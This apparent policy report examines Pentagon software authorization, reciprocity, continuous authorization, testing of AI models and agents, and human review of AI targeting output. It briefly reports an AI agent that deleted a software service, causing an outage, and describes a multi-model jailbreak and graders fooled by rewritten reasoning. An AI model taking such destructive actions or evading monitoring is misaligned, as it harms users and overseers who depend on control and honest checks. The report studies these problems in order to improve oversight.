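Officials like reciprocity in principle. In a survey of 200 Pentagon decision makers involved in authorization, 97 percent said using it more would speed up approval. But 44 percent called a presumption of reciprocity largely "aspirational", and 9 percent thought it impossible. Second Front, which profits when repeated assessments are a burden, commissioned the survey, and Defense One (2026) published the results as sponsored content.

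Carroll first points to the differing controls and templates that already slow a first approval. Because of them, a program that builds the same capability for two units of one service may have to write two sets of paperwork.

The packages are also hard to find. The military, the intelligence agencies, and FedRAMP, the civilian cloud program, each keep theirs in a separate system, and nobody can search across all three. The official who issued an approval has to grant access to its package by hand. Some program managers never learn that a reusable assessment exists. Those who get a package have to work out which of its controls still apply.

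An official who has another office's approval package still has little reason to accept it, because accepting it means answering for someone else's judgment, while the program benefits from the time saved. Officials also have little reason to go first. Government auditors found that civilian agencies wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor their authorization because of the cost, although every later agency would have benefited.

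The Pentagon's 2024 reciprocity playbook tells officials to take disputes to the chief information officer. In Carroll's example, when the Army official turns down the drone swarm, the program manager could wait for the chief information officer's ruling. But the unit needs the drones, so the manager writes a new package to suit the Army instead. "Reciprocity becomes replication with extra steps," Carroll writes. If real managers do the same, few disputes will reach the chief information officer, and headquarters will think reciprocity works better than it does.

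Some of the reluctance to reuse approvals is sensible, because a unit that connects the same drones to a different network, or hands them to less experienced operators, has changed the risk. Carroll accepts that the first assessment can be highly relevant or out of date in a new setting. The receiving official ought to review what has changed, but without a common format it is often quicker to start again.

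### Common lists, common formats and a presumption

Carroll's proposal to publish each organization's critical controls would help with reuse as well as first approvals, because an Army official could see which Army requirements the Air Force had already checked. Congress took a partial step in the defense law for fiscal year 2025. The law told the Pentagon to keep a digital directory of all its authorizing officials and to write a policy presuming that officials accept one another's software accreditation, according to Carahsoft's *Modernizing the Department of Defense's Authorization to Operate Process For Agility*. NDIA, a defense industry association, supported the provision and noted that the final text brought its deadline forward by 90 days. Yet in August 2026 Carroll still found no consolidated, accessible directory, so either the Pentagon has not built it or the people who need it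 cannot see it.

Carroll would also require packages to use the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, a NIST format that replaces Word files and PDFs with structured data. Software can check this data and move it from one agency's system to another. Developers could keep their own tools as long as the output followed the format. Carroll considered letting each official keep separate forms and using AI to translate between them, much as tax software handles different state codes. The objection is that translation gets less accurate as the forms diverge, and ambiguous requirements would lead the AI to make confident mistakes. A common format would not persuade the Army official to value the same controls, but it would show whether the dispute was about security or formatting.

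The Army has started to build something similar. Project Gatekeeper, which went live on October 23, 2026, lets vendors submit code to isolated test environments before they have a contract. Software scans the code, checks it against security requirements and produces standard compliance documents. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports that some vendors had waited six to eight months or longer, and that the Army says the project can cut evaluation cycles from months to minutes. David Wright, an Army software official, told a conference that the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements" but to make the process easier to access, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026).

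The turnaround time given in minutes refers to Gatekeeper's scan. MeriTalk's *Army's Project Gatekeeper Aims to Speed AI-Assisted Software Approval* reports that authorizing officials keep the final decision and that a vendor still has to find a unit or program office that wants the product. For now, vendors also need a Defense Department access card to log in. The Army describes startups without defense contracts as the main beneficiaries, but they are the least likely to have a card. The Army plans to open the platform to the public soon. Nothing published so far requires the Navy to accept Gatekeeper's documents.

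The most ambitious fix is to presume that one approval is adequate everywhere. Congress created such a presumption for civilian agencies in December 2022, when it wrote FedRAMP into law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Codified* (2023) explains that an agency must presume a cloud service with a FedRAMP authorization is secure enough. That presumption covers only unclassified clouds. Military policy still calls for each official to give every system "careful consideration", which encourages a fresh review.

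Carroll would extend the presumption to defined classes of military and intelligence systems. Once a system met the published critical controls and any military or intelligence official had approved it at the right classification level, every service could field it immediately. A short "no list" would name the exceptions. Carroll suggests nuclear command satellites, piloted next-generation fighters, nuclear submarines and old systems that nobody has modernized. An official who wanted to add a system to the list would have to argue for it, which would move the burden of proof from the program to the reviewer. The list would cover only the reuse of security approvals, so an autonomous weapon would still need its senior review regardless of its network approval.

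Carroll rates this reform as easy, but it depends on another rated as hard, in which AI agents continuously attack fielded systems as an enemy would to find weaknesses. Without that, officials would give up their second review and rely on monitoring that few programs manage today. Starting with unclassified office software would be safer because a wrong approval there does limited damage.

### Objections and replies

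A flaw in a shared platform affects every application that runs on it. If 20 applications run in separate environments, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, one is exposed on average. If all 20 run on a single platform with the same 5 percent chance, the average is still one, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 are exposed at once. That is worse for an armed force, which can work around one broken application but not 20 at the same time.

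Defenders of shared platforms can reply that a specialist team will probably bring the 5 percent down and can fix a flaw once for everybody. Separate environments are also less independent than they look, because many run on the same few commercial clouds. These are good arguments for most software, but a shared platform could still fail for all its users at once, so units need a way to do their most important jobs when it is down.

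A platform can also hold security back. An Amazon cloud employee told Carroll that slow approvals delay the company's newer and safer designs in its government clouds, and every application on top inherits the older version. FedRAMP approved the Microsoft cloud despite its own reviewers' doubts, and because other agencies then presume the product is adequate, a weak first decision can spread to them.

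The presumption would also make it more tempting to shop for a lenient official. If ten officials each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving an insecure system, a program that could try all ten would have about a 65 percent chance of getting an approval. Today that approval covers one mission, but under Carroll's proposal it would open every service to the system. Publishing who approves what would make lenient officials easier to find. Common critical controls should narrow the differences between officials, and a central record of refusals would show each official whether others had already declined the system. Carroll does not propose such a record, but the presumption seems risky without one.

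People may also treat an approval as covering more than reviewers examined. When GenAI.mil opened, the Department of Defense said that certification at level 5 made its tools "secure for operational use". But a security certification does not show that an agent's estimate for an operation is sound. Critics of AI agents cite an Amazon agent that reportedly deleted a software service to upgrade it, causing a 13-hour outage. Asked about such worries, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the authorization demonstrated "rigorous security controls", which does not address whether the agents are reliable. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief digital and AI officer, credited the department's testers with working on the reliability of AI workflows, but they can hardly have examined all 103,000 agents.

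An AI system's outputs can also be more sensitive than the information it was approved to handle. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives a hypothetical example of a system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, all properly protected. If someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the answer is a list of vulnerabilities more sensitive than any of the source documents. Reviewers who set the system's impact level from its inputs would have missed this.

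Requiring a new authorization for every agent would end the experiment, and most agents that draft reports do not warrant one. The department could instead state what the platform's approval excludes, such as target files or combined readiness data, and check a sample of the most heavily used agents. The platform had about 180,000 sessions a week by mid-April, so those agents should be easy to identify.

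Shared platforms also make units depend on a few suppliers. When the Pentagon moved to blacklist Anthropic in early 2026, the company's Claude was the only model from GenAI.mil's original partners that was also part of the department's classified work. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, later said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The eight classified agreements are one response. Another is the wider choice of models on GenAI.mil. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models joined Google's Gemini there in August. Lauren Kahn, the Georgetown analyst, sees a further benefit in this choice, because users who can compare several models learn sooner that they differ in accuracy.

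Offering three models does not make it easy to switch between them. Staff built their 103,000 agents with a Google tool, and ChatGPT has its own kind of custom assistant, so moving an agent would probably mean rebuilding it. A supplier may also have a conflict of interest if it helps approve other vendors' products. *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* (Harper, 2026) reported in November that the Army intended to use OpenAI, which already sells the department a chatbot, to help speed up the accreditation of other vendors' software. The Army can limit that conflict by letting vendors use a rival's model for the same scan, and its September plan had vendors bring their own access to commercial models. To make agents easier to move, the Pentagon could make export in a common format a condition of approval. Suppliers would have little reason to refuse before they were on the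 platform, and users would not have to rush to save their work, as NIPRGPT's users did when they had three weeks.

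## Testing and monitoring software that keeps changing

Reusing an approval makes sense only while the approved tool stays much the same, and AI tools rarely do. Suppliers replace the model, the input data changes, and users use the tool for tasks that nobody tested. Even a thorough test before release can be out of date by the time a unit relies on the tool.

### Why one test goes out of date

An AI model's accuracy can fall even if nobody changes the model, because it depends on how closely present conditions resemble the training data. Ordinary software, such as a fuel calculator, usually keeps giving the same answers unless someone changes it. Maven's early trouble with snow was an example of this loss of accuracy, and an enemy can cause the same problem deliberately by repainting vehicles or changing how convoys drive.

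Replacing the model creates a different risk. A new commercial model usually scores better on average, but it can do worse on the one job a unit cares about. Suppose a supply office uses a chatbot to copy part numbers from scanned forms, and the new model reasons better but drops leading zeros that the old one kept. The new model would score higher on a general benchmark, but the office would order the wrong parts. Kroger's argument for comparing an update with the version in use applies to models only if someone has counted the errors both versions make on the same job.

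New uses are harder to detect because neither the supplier nor the engineers have changed anything. The only sign may be in the logs, where someone could compare users' current requests with those tried in testing.

### Thirty days to retest

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy tells the CDAO to work with vendors to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. The target will be "a primary procurement criterion", so a vendor that cannot keep up may lose business. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate (Department of War). Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's summary for contractors, notes that the CDAO must report monthly on how fast the Pentagon is deploying its priority AI projects. The strategy calls for measures of usage and mission impact as well, but names none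 for how often a model is wrong.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on how rare the important errors are. Showing with 95 percent confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, the first test takes 50 hours and the second takes 500, or two and a half weeks for five people working full time.

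A month is therefore plenty of time to test a memo assistant, but it is barely enough for a targeting aid, and only if five experts work on nothing else and the model makes no mistakes. A single error in the targeting aid's test would raise the number of trials needed to about 4,700.

Much of this work need not be repeated for each new model. A test office can keep a set of cases with answers that experts have agreed on and run every new model through it. Software can compare the answers, and experts then look only at the cases where the new answer differs from the old one. The office would have to add recent cases as conditions change and keep some cases secret, because a supplier that saw them could train on them. This works best where there is one right answer, such as a part number, and someone would still have to read output such as a campaign plan.

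For riskier uses, a headquarters could also run the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, giving both the same real requests while staff act only on the old model's answers. This would take some computing and the experts' time. The targeting aid would then miss the 30-day target, and the strategy makes no exception for the aid because it calls for rapid model updates "across all echelons". However, ChatGPT took so long to reach GenAI.mil that retesting may not yet be the main obstacle.

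### Continuous authorization

Security officials have the same problem with one-time authorizations. Until a 2022 memorandum introduced continuous authorization, developers generally had to submit a new security package before making a significant update, according to FedTech (2025).

Continuous authorization, or cATO, shifts approval from the product toward the organization that makes it, much as a health inspector licenses a kitchen instead of every dish. Under the *cATO Evaluation Criteria*, a guide from the Pentagon's chief information officer, an organization with this status can assess and release new components itself if they stay within agreed risk limits and inside the boundary of the authorized system. Officials keep assessing the organization's processes, its team's skills and the platform it builds on.

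A change that breaks those limits would go back to the official. But neither the limits nor the three things officials assess cover the quality of a model's answers, so some of the changes that matter most for AI may not trigger a review.

| Change | Likely result under continuous authorization | What would catch a loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A patch for a known flaw | The team tests and releases it | Rerunning the saved test cases |
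| A newer model from the same supplier | The team can release it if the security risk stays within limits | Comparing both models on the unit's own cases |
| A connection to a new data source | New review if it crosses the system's boundary | Fresh test cases that use the new data |
| Users take up a new task | Probably nothing | Usage logs, if someone reads them |

The Pentagon's rules for software programs, as summarized in the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, call for automated security testing and monitoring that support continuous authorization as far as practicable. They also call for new releases at least once a year. That minimum is slow for a tool whose underlying model may change several times a year.

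Kroger argues that most people treat continuous authorization as a certificate, when it should be a habit of releasing software securely every day. Reviewers then judge new teams by the standards of teams that have had years of practice. A company that has just won its first defense contract has no such record. When the DoD CIO's *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* was published, MeriTalk reported that many defense agencies still considered authorization the longest step in deploying software.

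### The 2025 construct and its costs

On September 24, 2025, the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of the Risk Management Framework, which it criticized for static checklists and "snapshot in time" assessments (Department of War). The new construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operations.

The new phases correspond closely to the old steps. The DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page diagram, puts preparing, categorizing and choosing controls under design. Implementation becomes build, assessment becomes test, authorization becomes onboarding and monitoring becomes operations. A program manager still has to find an official and learn what that official wants. Carroll finds that reforms have barely changed this early stage.

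The end of the process changes more. Before a system joins the network, a cybersecurity service provider (an organization that defends part of the network) reviews the system's risks and checks the critical controls. The provider can connect the system fully or limit the connection, for example by isolating the system and adding sensors. Testers attack high-risk systems to look for weaknesses. Once a system sends its data to the monitoring service, it can qualify for continuous authorization.

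The provider's watch officer can also disconnect a system that becomes too risky. That makes early approval easier to justify, because the official can reverse a bad decision within hours. But disconnecting a system could cut off a unit in the middle of an operation, and the diagram shows no step for asking the unit first. Providers have at most 72 hours to triage an incident and 24 hours to report it to US Cyber Command, according to *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements* (Edwards, 2026).

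Neither the diagram nor the DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* shows who pays for all this. The Pentagon's newer software instruction makes the heads of the services and agencies responsible for finding the resources. In practice the money probably comes out of each program's budget unless a platform's owner covers it. Monitoring costs money every year, and a program with one year of funding, like Carroll's drone swarm, cannot promise to keep it up.

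Carroll would have programs budget explicitly for automated attacks on their own systems, either by setting aside a fixed percentage of their budget or by including the cost in their formal estimates. Contractors could earn award fees for fixing new weaknesses quickly, and the department could remove systems whose owners ignored known flaws. A fixed percentage is easy to administer, but a large, simple program would pay more than a small one that is more exposed to attack. An estimate could fit the risk better, though a program manager short of money would be tempted to make it too low. Shared platforms avoid part of the problem because 20 applications can split the cost of one monitoring team.

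### Evidence that software can produce

Automation can take over much of the paperwork without requiring the unit using the tool to file anything. When a developer submits a change, an automated pipeline builds the software, runs the tests, scans for known flaws, lists every component and adds a signed record of the build. Each step produces a machine-readable file. An authorizing official's software could use these files to check that nothing is missing and, when researchers discover a new flaw, to find every system that contains the faulty component.

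The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction its chief information officer approved on August 31, makes this kind of evidence a condition for running software on the department's networks. Authorizing officials are to accept such evidence from shared platforms instead of repeating assessments. This goes further than a general appeal for reciprocity, but the chief information officer still has to define and maintain the evidence formats. Officials who receive incompatible files will have to go back to reading PDFs.

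The instruction also covers the AI models themselves. For each AI-enabled capability, the responsible service or agency must:

- work out the risks of that particular use
- set measurable performance benchmarks
- check that the tool meets them before deployment
- keep monitoring them while the tool is in operation

These rules address the gap in monitoring that GAO found. They do not specify how often to check, or how far a score may fall before someone must withdraw the tool. They also exempt research and prototypes until the software moves into acquisition or operational use, so a unit could quietly rely on a prototype for some time before anyone applies the rules.

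Developers remain accountable for code that AI writes for them. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, took this to mean that personnel could be "on the hook" if things go badly. This rule should make developers more careful, but may also make some reluctant to use the AI tools that the same instruction encourages.

Automated evidence has limits, and the instruction addresses some of them. Programs must still hold periodic, independent government tests of their cybersecurity, in which people look for routes of attack that the scans missed. Checking accuracy is harder to automate. A log can show that an analyst accepted a recommendation, but someone has to check separately whether the recommendation was right.

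A unit could supply that missing information with little effort. Users could mark a bad answer with one click, and an experienced member could spend an hour a month checking a random sample of outputs, since users won't flag errors they don't notice. Other units could then learn what was found through a proposed repository of AI incidents.

Detailed logs have drawbacks. The Pentagon applies privacy law to usage data that can identify a person, and soldiers who think their commander reads their questions may go back to using their phones instead. Carroll also warns that collecting information about many systems' weaknesses in one place gives intruders a valuable target.

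### What field use can and cannot test

Hegseth's strategy proposes to measure success through "continuous field experimentation", which means giving tools to operators, collecting feedback within days and releasing updates. Ukraine's drone program is the best evidence that this can work, since its two-week approvals relied on units to find the remaining problems.

Small attack drones suit this approach because they are cheap, a person flies them, and the crew can see when one fails. If a model fails on 30 percent of its flights, a unit that flies it 20 times is almost certain to notice. Flying against Russian jamming also tests the drones more realistically than any test range does.

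Field use is a much worse way to find rare errors. If a targeting aid misidentifies 1 building in 1,000, a unit that uses it 20 times has about a 2 percent chance of encountering the error. Even then, the unit would probably not recognize it, because a strike on the wrong building can look like a success on a screen. A two-week approval for such a tool would expose people in misidentified buildings to strikes before its errors were found.

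Limited testing that leaves out enemy countermeasures can miss weaknesses such as the Switchblade drone's vulnerability to Russian jamming. More months of testing in clear conditions would not have exposed this problem, but a few days of realistic jamming might have. The drones were also too expensive to use up in trial and error.

The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, is an example of the opposite problem. It first flew in 2013, and the Navy declared it ready for operations in 2019. Testing probably took up only part of that time, since engineering and budgets also slow such programs. An aircraft that flies from a crowded ship needs more checking than a disposable drone, but six years is long enough for its software and its likely enemies to change substantially. Testing in stages might have let crews use the aircraft for low-risk flights earlier, while testers worked through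 the harder cases.

### The test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that people outside a program would judge whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The stated reason was that some of its functions were redundant or not required by law.

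Former directors of the office objected to losing so much independent testing capacity. They can be expected to defend the office, but their objection has merit because a program manager under pressure to field a tool has little reason to look for its worst failures. Kane and Chaudhry's case for assurance also depends on commanders believing the results, and commanders are more likely to believe an independent tester than the seller.

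The office oversees only designated programs, so the cut matters most for major weapons and for large systems such as those that recommend targets. Its job has also grown since the cut. Under the September 2026 instruction, the director has to adapt test policy to software that changes constantly, and testers must plan early, observe development and accept automated test results that are realistic enough. An automated pipeline cannot supply the expertise needed to decide whether a simulation is realistic enough.

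Automation could free testers from routine checks, so a smaller staff might still manage if it concentrated on the riskiest systems. The department could show whether the staff is keeping up by publishing how many AI-enabled programs the office oversees, how many it has tested and how long the tests took. Headcount alone can't show whether the office was too large before 2025.

### What agents add

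AI agents are harder to test than chatbots because they use tools and memory and choose each step of a task themselves. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. In its announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much testing can establish about such systems. It draws on about a dozen interviews and 240 testing practices from public documents, mainly American, British and NATO. It concludes that established practice relies on eight assumptions and that AI agents weaken all of them.

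| Standard tests assume that | An agent can |
|---|---|
| testers can sort behavior into types and sample each | combine its tools into actions nobody listed |
| testers know the inputs in advance | choose which sources to consult |
| the set of connected systems is fixed | gain tools and partner agents after approval |
| repeated trials are independent and comparable | carry an early variation into every later step |
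| test results hold until someone declares a change | behave differently because of what it remembers |
| the objective stays the same | reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| parts behave together as they did alone | act on another agent's unpredictable output |
| a person can follow the system and stop it | work faster than the person can follow |

Small error rates become serious over long chains of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and a single wrong step spoils the task, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61 percent of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so the true figure could be higher. A tester who examines only the final answer will miss an agent that reached a good plan by an unsafe route. The rule of 3,000 clean trials applies only if the trials are independent.

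Sampling by type can also miss differences that matter to commanders. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that proposes moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that would go to a different support area. The other protects the main attack and would leave an hour before it begins. A conventional test plan might treat both as reassignments, check one and assume the other is fine.

The most difficult case for existing oversight is an agent that changes while its version number stays the same. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of ships and aircraft for a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next. Over time it mixes sensor data with its own earlier inferences, and the incoming officer cannot tell which is which. Nothing triggers a new review because nobody has installed an update.

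Testing agents one at a time does not show whether they are safe as a team. The paper cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output from a pair of models 43 percent of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3 percent of the time. This was a deliberate attack on a laboratory setup, so the rates are weak evidence about a military network, but the experiment does show that models can be unsafe together even when each does well in separate safety tests.

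Using AI to grade agents would save labor, but AI graders are also unreliable. According to research reviewed in the paper, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions can increase a grader's false positives by up to 90 percent. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes could exploit this, so AI graders are better suited to choosing which runs a person should examine than to certifying a system.

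This case is more logical than experimental, since Richard and colleagues inferred the eight weaknesses from how agents work and how testers describe their methods, without testing a military agent. Classified programs may already have solutions, and many of the remedies the paper discusses come from preprints and are untested in command and control. The argument about memory is still hard to dispute because it follows from the purpose of memory. Without memory, an agent would be easier to certify but much less useful to the next watch.

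### What testing leaves to governance

Richard and colleagues suggest making narrower claims about agents, and don't conclude that armed forces should stop using them. Testers may be unable to show that an agent is safe in general, but they might show that it performs one role, with certain data, within a measured range of variation. Some limits can be built into the software around the agent. For example, a separate program can check each action before the agent carries it out and block any that needs a commander's permission. These checks have to be quick, accurate and affordable, and one of the paper's interviewees described having to trade those qualities off against each other.

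Another method is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when officials approved it. Engineers periodically give the copy a sample of the working agent's inputs and compare the results. This would reveal gradual changes that ordinary monitoring can miss, since a monitor that keeps updating its baseline will adjust to a slow decline. But the two versions will also differ when the working agent has learned something useful, so a person has to judge whether each difference is an improvement.

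Nobody yet knows how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, the unit will be waiting for review every week, and if it is too high, the monitoring achieves nothing. Until there is better evidence, a responsible official has to set the threshold, and someone has to be accountable for the consequences. The paper proposes that each approval state the conditions under which it expires and name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. It also points to medical device regulation, where a manufacturer can get advance approval for a defined range of future changes.

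For the naval agent, such an approval could cover one task group and a fixed list of sensors. It might allow routine model updates that pass the saved test cases. It might lapse if engineers gave the agent a new tool, or if the agent's picture differed from the frozen copy's by more than an agreed amount. Software can detect each of these conditions, so the crew would not have to report them.

Expiry dates on approvals could easily recreate the delays of the old three-year authorization on a shorter cycle. If an approval lapsed every 90 days regardless of evidence, there would be four reviews a year, and they would probably be rushed. It would be better to renew approvals automatically while the monitoring data are current and within limits, and to have a person review only the exceptions. The named owner would also need enough staff to review them and a tested way for the crew to work without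 the agent in the meantime.

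## Human review of AI output during operations

Testers can estimate how often an AI tool will be wrong, but the people who review its output during operations have to catch each error before anyone acts on it. Armed forces rely heavily on this review to defend their use of AI. Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process vast amounts of information in the Iran war while humans made the final decision on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Human approval is a useful check only if the person giving it has enough time and information to reject the AI's recommendation.

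### What reviewers can check

US forces call a target they select in advance, such as a naval base or a command post, a deliberate target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, described how these targets are reviewed, based on interviews with former military leaders. Central Command keeps a list of them that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers scrutinize it. Reviewers look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images of the site pixel by pixel.

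Maven now does much of the work between the target list and the strike. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), it puts satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence on one screen, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Claude ranks the targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The reviewer therefore gets a package that looks finished, but has to open the files behind the summary to check it, and may also need information that those files lack.

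| | Report drafted by a chatbot | Strike on a fixed site | Missile defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the output | The person who asked for it | Analysts, lawyers and the approving officer | The crew at the console |
| What they can check | The source documents | Imagery, intelligence files and public records | Speed, course and radio identification |
| How long they have | Hours or days | A day or two, but perhaps minutes in a large campaign | Seconds or a few minutes |
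| Who can stop it | The user or a supervisor | A reviewer can object, and the approving officer decides | A crew member can halt the engagement |

No US rule sets how many minutes a person must spend reviewing AI output, and the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not either. The law of war sets a standard of effort, which Human Rights Watch (2026) summarizes as a duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. What is feasible depends partly on who controls the timing. A ship's crew cannot choose how long it has to respond to an incoming missile, but a headquarters planning the first day of its own air campaign largely decides how much time its reviewers get.

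### How many reviewers Maven needs

Maven's throughput has grown far faster than anyone could train reviewers. It rose from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000, according to figures Steckler cites. A careful check might take ten minutes, though that is an assumption and probably a low one for a site near civilians.

| Targets processed a day | Hours of review at ten minutes each | Reviewers on eight-hour shifts | Time per target if only two reviewers are available |
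|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 | 2 | About 10 minutes |
| 1,000 | 167 | 21 | About 1 minute |
| 5,000 | 833 | 104 | About 12 seconds |

If a headquarters kept its two reviewers at 5,000 targets a day, it would still have a human in the loop, but the reviewers would have only 12 seconds per target, which is hardly long enough to open the file.

Not every processed target is struck, though. Steckler reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take seven reviewers, and spending an hour on each would take 43, which a theater headquarters could manage. So it makes sense to sort the 5,000 quickly and save the careful check for targets that someone intends to hit. That check would also come late, when the information is most likely to show recent changes.

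The average daily number of targets understates how many reviewers are needed on the busiest day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and spending an hour on each would have required at least 125 reviewers. An attacker who chooses the date can spread most of that work over the preceding weeks and check only for changes on the last day. This takes planning and a willingness to drop targets that reviewers haven't finished checking.

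Faster processing also removes some informal checks. People who build a target file by hand look at the site as they work, and some of them notice signs of civilian use, such as a playground. The military says AI can do in seconds work that took hours or sometimes days, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and formal review then becomes the slowest step. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told Albergotti there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

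Sullivan points out that lawyers weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike, never for a campaign as a whole. With each new lawful target, some civilian deaths may count as proportionate. With AI tools, Israeli forces went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Total civilian deaths could therefore rise steeply without any reviewer making a mistake, and only a commander who tracks the total could do anything about it.

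Early reports from Gaza also claimed that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from the Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think this claim was probably wrong, and that the errors reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the important decision was the choice of that confidence level, which was made before any operator saw a name.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

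Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. Nearly all the military evidence concerns errors of commission, which are easier to stage in an experiment.

In the largest experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each person did the aircraft task that the West Point cadets repeated in 2025, with five practice rounds and then ten timed ones. In most of the timed rounds, an AI or a human analyst gave advice that was right or wrong at random.

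People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. The human analyst was more persuasive than the AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but less persuasive when testing was described as still under way. This may be because people expect an AI to do better than a human analyst when neither is fully tested. Over-reliance also varied with knowledge of AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little are the most overconfident.

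However, switching is not always a mistake, and many of these people had good reason to want help. In practice they got 2.65 out of five answers right, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so the 23 percent is a better measure of how persuasive the advice was than of how many errors a trained reviewer would let through.

The West Point experiment comes closer. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which a careful person could confirm the right answer from the picture. The 236 cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the 702 young civilians. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could make this mistake. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for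 civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. The plausible range for cadets is about 4 to 12 percent.

When the AI was wrong, future officers who had the evidence in front of them deferred to it about one time in twelve, which is somewhat reassuring.

The aircraft experiments probably make reviewers look better than they would be in real review. Every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas a reviewer using Maven sees the machine's answer first and has to look for reasons to doubt it. Participants also only had to compare a wing and a tail with a guide, not judge fluent prose from a language model, where the error may be an omitted fact. The Australian experiment in which wrong labels failed to sway 81 cadets has the same limit, because the cadets could see the approaching stranger for themselves.

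Reviewers may become worse at catching errors as a tool improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch 60 percent of its errors, so that 4 percent of its output is wrong and gets through. If a later version is wrong 1 percent of the time and bored reviewers catch only 20 percent of its errors, 0.8 percent gets through. In this example, the later version is still much safer, but the reviewers contribute very little, and a commander who counts on them as a safeguard is mistaken.

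### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis, offer a longer record of people reviewing a machine's advice under pressure. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them as friendly, unknown or hostile, and can fire without human input while an operator stands ready to halt the engagement. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used them.

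Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the Patriot's default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew almost no time to decide. Critics later faulted the training for emphasizing rote drills over judgment. The system's success in the 1991 Gulf War also gave crews a reason to trust it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two of 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft, according to Breaking Defense. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to confirm the engagement, and the operator confirmed it against a track the system had misidentified. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

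The Navy involved more people in the decision. Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a radar track, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 training manual warned crews that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft might be faulty and told them to get as many air units as possible onto an unidentified contact. It also told them to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short and it had not replied correctly, so distrust of the equipment did not always make a crew slower to fire.

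Skepticism did not prevent the USS Vincennes from shooting down an airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the airliner climbing after takeoff, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian ships, had been warned of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier.

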